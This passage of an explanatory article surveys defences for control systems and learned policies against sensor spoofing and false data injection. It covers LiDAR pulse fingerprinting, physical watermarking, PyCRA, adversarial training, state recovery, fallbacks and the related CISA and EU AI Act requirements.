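A LiDAR can randomise its pulses instead, but varying only the gap between two pulses was not enough against Sato and colleagues' faster attack. The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* is designed to vary the relative strength of the two pulses as well. It accepts an echo only if:

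|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are small tolerances. The ratio is a useful signature because both pulses travel the same path and lose the same fraction of their strength. If the LiDAR sends pulses in the ratio 5:3, a genuine echo should come back in the ratio 5:3, however faint it is.

In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, high-frequency spoofing destroyed every measurement without this check, while 73 per cent survived with it. This result is promising but preliminary, because the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. The chip has not yet performed the check in real time. They also tested only the original high-frequency attack, not one in which the attacker adjusts pulse strengths to raise the chance of a match. An attacker who relays the LiDAR's own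 pulses would meet both conditions.

### Watermarking the commands

The watermark mentioned earlier as a defence against replay attacks tests whether the measurements respond to the controller's commands. Yilin Mo, Sean Weerakkody and Bruno Sinopoli set out the method, called physical watermarking, in a 2015 article, *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*. The controller adds a small random signal to each command:

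u = u_c + e

Here u_c is the command it would have given anyway, and e is a random number with an average of zero and a variance of σ², which the attacker does not know. In the water tank, e might be an extra centimetre of water in one step and half a centimetre less in the next. The model includes e in its prediction of the next level. A genuine reading includes it too, so e cancels out of the residual r. A replayed reading contains only the watermark from the day of the recording, so the current one remains in the residual with its sign reversed. Over many readings, the average of e × r is:

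0 for genuine readings, and −σ² for replayed ones

The tank's residual normally scatters by about 22 cm, so the controller must average many readings before the difference that reveals a replay stands out clearly from the noise. It needs about 1,100 readings when σ is 2 cm, but only about 280 when σ is 4 cm. The larger watermark also makes the level less steady. If the controller corrects each disturbance one step later, the watermark adds σ² to the variance of the real level, or 4 cm² in the first case and 16 cm² in the second.

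*Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) finds the same relationship for a standard linear controller, whose cost combines squared errors and squared commands. The cost rises in proportion to the watermark's variance. In the paper's simulation, the chosen watermark raised the cost by 40 per cent, a large loss of performance for a plant that may never face a replay attack. Without the watermark, though, the evidence of an attack from each new replayed reading fell to zero over time.

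Watermarking also works against some attackers who use a model of the plant to invent readings. *Covariance-Robust Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) cites a proof that if an attack replaces the true output with a simulated one and keeps passing the watermark tests, the average squared size of the falsification must shrink towards zero. This is a long-run average, so it does not rule out a short attack that does its damage before the tests have enough data.

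Two other attacks evade the correlation test. An attacker who adds a slowly growing offset to the live reading leaves the response to the watermark intact, because the reading still rises and falls with e. An attacker who can read the commands can reproduce that response. The attack described by Khojasteh and colleagues does this by feeding every command, including any watermark, into a learned model of the plant.

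Watermarking requires the controller to have a good model of the plant. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, developed a method that learns an unknown linear plant and the best watermark for it at the same time. There is less evidence on watermarking with learned policies. According to *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026), research has concentrated on standard linear controllers, perhaps because adding a watermark does not change their best control rule. A neural network that reacts sharply to small changes might tolerate the added disturbance less well.

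### Switching the sensor off for a moment

Active sensors, such as radar, LiDAR and ultrasonic sensors, send out energy and measure what comes back. In PyCRA (short for physical challenge-response authentication), which Shoukry and colleagues first presented in 2015, such a sensor stops emitting at random moments. Its output is:

B(t) = u(t) × A(t)

where A(t) is the normal signal and u(t) is either 1 or 0. When u is 0, the measured object has nothing to reflect, so any signal that still arrives must come from somewhere else. The sensor takes no useful measurement during the pause, which therefore has to be short, on the order of milliseconds.

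An attacker who knows about the test will watch for the silence and stop transmitting too. Shoukry and colleagues argue that no attacker can physically do this instantly, because every transmitter's signal takes time to fade. The sensor's own signal also fades gradually, so they use a model to predict how it should fade and check whether the measured signal differs from the prediction. They tested the method on a magnetic sensor that measures the speed of a toothed wheel, like those in anti-lock brakes. At 10,000 samples a second, it reliably detected attackers who took at least 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds to switch off, and at 30,000 samples a second, those who took at least 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds. With 10 to 15 milliseconds, the sensor could usually also identify the false frequencies and recover the true wheel speed.

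The sensor can also make it harder for an attacker to tell when each silence has ended by resuming with a weak signal, which is hard to detect amid noise, before returning to full strength. Reducing the signal's strength by a factor of β makes the attacker's delay in detecting it β² times as long, so a signal at a third of its normal strength takes nine times as long to detect. An attacker who guesses wrongly and starts transmitting during the silence reveals the attack.

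The result did not hold for faster attackers, because the sensor can detect a leftover signal only if it samples before that signal disappears. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed in theory that an attacker can bypass PyCRA completely, and demonstrated this on a real medical drop counter, which monitors the flow of an infusion, using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple electrical parts. This is compatible with the earlier experiment because Shoukry and colleagues based their security claim on magnetic coils, which they found take much longer than 0.2 milliseconds to switch off. Drop counters generally use light, and a light source can switch off far faster.

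Faster sampling would help the defender, but an attacker can also buy faster electronics. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust and general defence against the spoofing of active sensors existed at the time. PyCRA can still detect a crude attacker who keeps transmitting while the sensor's own signal is off. It cannot detect a mirror, which has no laser light to reflect during that interval, and it cannot protect a thermometer or a camera, which emit no signal to switch off.

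## Can a controller stay safe while some of its data are false?

A watermark or a pause in a LiDAR's pulses can reveal that a measurement is false, but neither supplies the true value, which the machine usually still needs. A drone must keep flying or land, and a chemical reactor may need cooling long after an emergency shutdown. Andersson and Dán (2026) argue in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* that detection alone is insufficient, because a control system that cannot respond properly to an alarm is still vulnerable.

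### Training with false observations

A policy can learn to cope with false data if its training includes some. Adversarial training does this by falsifying observations while the policy learns. Fan and colleagues tested policies trained this way against their own attack, which learns from recordings of safe behaviour. They also tested policies trained to keep their actions steady when an observation changes slightly. The table shows the average number of safety violations per run under attack.

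| How the policy was trained | Car task | Drone task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8 | 65.6 |
| Against attacks that maximise reward | 66.6 | 210.3 |
| Against attacks that maximise violations | 65.1 | 108.2 |
| With random errors | 71.9 | 259.2 |
| To keep actions steady (best version) | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Training on falsified observations helped somewhat on the car task but made things worse on the drone task. The same policies handled random errors well, however, with at most 15 violations on the car task compared with 48 for the ordinary policy. Testing with random errors alone would therefore have been misleading.

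On the drone task, keeping actions steady cut the reward without any attack from 1,137 to 553, and one version earned so little that the researchers left it out. A wider safety margin reduced the reward less. On a second car task, policies that drove more slowly earned 7 to 15 per cent less than the ordinary policy. They committed no violations at the two smaller limits on the false data. At the largest limit they committed 29 to 68 per run, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy.

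*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid both problems with a drone controller trained in two stages. In the first, a "teacher" network receives the drone's measurements and information that no real drone would have: which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. It condenses these inputs into 20 numbers, and a policy learns to fly from those numbers alone. In the second stage, a "student" network learns to produce the same 20 numbers from the last 200 time steps of ordinary sensor data. The drone then flies with the student and the unchanged policy. The method uses past readings because a single false reading can look normal while a sequence of them shows a trend.

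The researchers tested ARMOR on a simulated quadcopter and counted a flight as successful if it ended within 5 metres of its goal. They compared it with adversarial training and with a hybrid design that switches between a learned policy and a simple conventional controller.

| Sensor attacked | Hybrid: success | Hybrid: crashes | Adversarial training: success | ARMOR: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
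| GPS | 40% | 50% | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | 32% | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | 30% | 50% | 80% | 83% |
| Magnetometer | 62% | 15% | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow (camera-based motion sensor) | 46% | 30% | 83% | 90% |

Neither ARMOR nor the adversarially trained policy crashed in these tests, and the gap between them is small. The gap widened when the false GPS error grew slowly, with ARMOR succeeding in 80.7 per cent of flights and never crashing, while the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 63.2 per cent and crashed in 18.4 per cent.

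ARMOR outperformed the adversarially trained policy most on attacks that were missing from the training data. After training only on false GPS data, the adversarially trained policy never succeeded against a gyroscope attack, while ARMOR succeeded in 60 per cent of flights. When two sensors were attacked at once, ARMOR's success rate fell to between 50 and 55 per cent, and 8 to 10 per cent of flights crashed.

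ARMOR earned as much reward as an ordinary policy without attacks, so robustness does not always reduce performance. But the tested attacks followed preset patterns, and an adaptive attacker could search for false data that the student network misreads. The evidence also comes from one simulated vehicle.

### What a certificate covers

Tests can show only that a policy survived the attacks somebody tried. A certificate is a proof that no falsification within a stated limit can cause more than a stated amount of harm. For a neural network, software can obtain one by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a level reading of 2.00 m may be off by 5 cm, the input becomes the range from 1.95 to 2.05 m. When a unit in the network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, its output can shift by at most:

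Σ |wᵢ| δᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of input i and δᵢ is the largest error allowed in it. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives a range that contains every action the attacker could cause.

That range is usually too wide, because the calculation treats the units as independent. Suppose two units both pass on the level reading and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the ranges allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1 m. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so in a large network the certificate tends to be informative only for very small errors. Limiting the change in each action also does not limit the harm over a whole run. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved a bound for falsified observations that relates the two, but it too is informative only when the attacker can barely change the policy's actions.

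The water tank has a simpler certificate. Feedback brings the true level to 2.0 m minus the sensor error, so if the controller does not overshoot, an error of up to 0.8 m in either direction cannot raise the water above the rim at 2.8 m. The proof does not cover the one-metre error that made the tank overflow. An alarm can keep out sudden errors beyond the limit, but a slow drift can exceed it without triggering the alarm.

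### Rebuilding the true state

When an error is too large to tolerate, the controller can discard the suspect data and estimate what they should have been. The simplest way is to use the model to predict the current state from the last good estimate. Suppose the tank's model is set for users drawing off 1.0 cm of water a minute, but they really draw off 0.9 cm. The pump replaces 1.0 cm, so the level rises by a millimetre a minute and reaches the rim after about 13 hours. That may be long enough to send a technician. An unstable machine leaves far less time, because its own motion magnifies the error.

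A learned model can also fill gaps from whatever measurements remain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, developed such a method for traffic signals. After a separate detector has raised an alarm, MDRC rebuilds the list of queues and passes it to the existing signal controller. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data step by step, which also takes into account the previous traffic states and signal phase. If some sensors are missing, each step combines two parts:

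state = m × known values + (1 − m) × reconstructed values

where m is 1 for a working sensor and 0 for a missing one. The researchers trained the model on several cities in a way that lets it adapt to a new one with as few as 50 to 100 samples.

In simulations based on traffic data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, MDRC's average travel times were shorter than those of RobustLight, an earlier recovery method, by 6.77 per cent when the attacker added errors to the readings and by 12.75 per cent when sensors were missing. Some of the attacks were designed to mislead the signal controller, but none was tailored to the recovery model. Recovery can also make trips longer. In one Jinan test with random errors, the average trip took 335 seconds with MDRC and 321 seconds without it.

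The researchers also connected their system to real roadside radars and a commercial signal controller for 9.16 hours. The system delivered a decision in 99.79 per cent of its one-second cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. They estimate that recovery and control together take about 38 milliseconds per cycle. This is good evidence that the method is fast enough, but not that it shortens real journeys, because the test with missing sensors used an hour of recorded radar data.

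Recovery works best when the true signal survives somewhere in the data. A jammed LiDAR still receives genuine echoes, but they are weaker than the attacker's pulses, and the LiDAR normally discards the raw signal after picking out the strongest peak. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes a network that reconstructs the point cloud from this raw signal. Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once, which helps distinguish genuine echoes from the attack. The attacker's beam is wide enough to produce the same pattern in all the receivers, whereas genuine echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot.

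In physical tests, the network, trained only on simulated attacks, recovered 92 per cent of the hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73 per cent when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. The LiDAR was a special unit that outputs the raw signal, so the software could not simply be installed on existing cars.

### Testing whether a sensor can be trusted again

A controller that ignores a suspect sensor also has to decide when to rely on it again. Waiting too long deprives the controller of useful information, but resuming too soon lets the attacker mislead it again.

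Andersson and Dán's method starts from a map of which sensors contribute to which parts of the state estimate. When an anomaly detector flags part of the estimate, the software updates the probability that each contributing sensor is under attack. It switches off the sensors that are likely under attack and recomputes the recent estimates without them. If the probability for a sensor is close to 50%, the controller briefly applies a test input, chosen so that the next reading will help determine whether the sensor is under attack.

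To find that input, the software keeps two state estimates, one that uses the suspect sensor and one that leaves it out. The predictions that follow from them differ by:

F + Gu, with G = C(g(x̂₁) − g(x̂₀))

Here u is the test input, F is the difference without it, x̂₀ and x̂₁ are the two estimates, and g describes how strongly an input acts in a given state. The software picks the u that makes the difference as large as possible while keeping the machine safe under both estimates. This works only if the effect of an input depends on the state. For example, a push on a cart affects a tilted pole differently from an upright one. In the water tank, a litre raises the level by the same amount however full the tank is, so G is zero and no test input can increase the difference.

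The researchers ran ten-second simulations of a pole balanced on a cart with a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. They compared their method with Kalman filters that give less weight to suspicious readings, and with a method that ignores all sensors after an alarm and relies on prediction. With these other methods, the pole fell in every run once attacks lasted longer than half a second, even though the researchers supplied the prediction method with each attack's end time. Their method failed much less often. In one scenario, where an attack on the wheel sensor ended while another on the motion sensor continued, test inputs helped the software detect sooner that the wheel sensor was reliable again.

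Test inputs disturb the machine, so they are worth using only if attacks occur. When the researchers tuned the method on data without attacks, the best setting was never to use test inputs. The simulated attacks were constant offsets, and nobody has yet tried the method on a physical machine.

### Switching to something simpler

Engineers can also pair a learned policy with a conventional controller that they understand fully, and switch to it when something looks wrong. This helps if the policy is at fault, but much less if both controllers use the same false measurement, which may explain why the hybrid design in the ARMOR tests crashed in 15 to 60 per cent of flights. Software that blocks unsafe actions has the same weakness because, as Dash and colleagues point out, an action that looks safe in the falsely measured state can be dangerous in the real one.

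A fallback that needs no sensors, such as a fixed timetable for traffic signals, avoids this problem. The table shows average travel times, in seconds, from Li and colleagues' simulations with half the sensors missing. The last three columns are for a conventional controller that responds to queues.

| Traffic data | Fixed timetable | No recovery | RobustLight | MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 1,060 | 610 | 432 |
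| Jinan 2 | 369 | 1,210 | 756 | 912 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 1,110 | 571 | 371 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 1,187 | 564 | 440 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 783 | 447 | 350 |

Continuing without recovery was always the worst choice. MDRC clearly outperformed the timetable in Hangzhou, but it more than doubled the travel time in the second Jinan dataset. When one learned controller replaced the conventional one, the timetable was better in all three Jinan datasets, but with another learned controller it was better in only one. A city would have to test both options on its own traffic before choosing.

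An attacker can also exploit the fallback by triggering it. In the Cologne simulation described earlier, drivers waited longer under fixed timing than under the learned controller, even when the learned controller was receiving false reports from one road. If the junction switched to fixed timing at every alarm, an attacker would therefore cause a longer delay by setting off the alarm than by trying to fool the controller. Similarly, an attacker could force down a drone that lands whenever its sensors disagree by making them disagree. Raising the alarm threshold makes the fallback harder to trigger but lets more real attacks through.

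Handing control to a person has similar limits. Plymouth's staff could run their pumping stations by hand because water levels change slowly, but the Lion Air crew could not respond as quickly as Boeing had assumed. A person also needs a source of information other than the falsified display, such as a gauge on the tank.

### A limit that no algorithm removes

Suppose that over several hours the tank's pump adds enough water to raise the level by 80 cm, while the only sensor keeps reading 2.0 m. Users may have drawn off the added water, leaving the level at 2.0 m. Or they may have drawn off none, in which case the sensor's reading has drifted down by 80 cm and the water is at the rim, at 2.8 m. The readings and pump commands are identical in both cases, so any algorithm that receives only these must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 2.4 m is wrong by 0.4 m either way, and any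 other estimate has a larger error in one of the two cases. More data from the same sensor would not help, but a flow meter on the outlet would, because it measures the water drawn off, which differs between the two cases.

An independent float switch can prevent the overflow even if no one knows the true water level. Mounted at 2.6 m, it cuts power to the pump when the water lifts the float, whatever the sensor reports. The switch must act directly on the power supply, because an intruder who can rewrite the PLC's logic can disable any shutdown that relies on the PLC. The switch must also sit below the lowest point of the rim, unlike the backup probes at Taum Sauk. Someone has to test it regularly, since a stuck float looks normal until the water reaches it. Preventing a falsely high reading from draining the tank would require a second switch near the bottom.

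Such devices suit machines with a clear physical limit and a safe way to stop, such as a pump that can switch off. Stopping a car on a motorway is dangerous, so the car depends much more on having enough uncorrupted, independent sensors to recover the true state.

### What official texts require

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology. They ask operators to make sure that any process run with AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds in advance for when it should. Where AI actively updates control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person can intervene, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also want staff to learn to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and to keep up the skills needed to run the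 plant by hand. They advise against using large language models for safety decisions.

False alarms can stop production and distract operators, so the guidance advises operators to compare the expected number with the number of real events. It does not specify how large a falsification a plant should withstand, and compliance is voluntary.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. These duties fall mainly on the companies that supply the systems. The Act separately requires operators to monitor how a system works and assign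 competent people to oversee it, among other duties.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The earlier date applies to AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that protects a waterworks from overflow would probably count as a safety component, while software that only schedules pumps to save electricity might not.

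Article 15 does not apply directly to several of the machines most exposed to spoofing. Cars and civil aircraft, including drones, come under their own product laws, and the Act does not cover military systems. Under the amending law, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission can instead add AI safety requirements under the Machinery Regulation.
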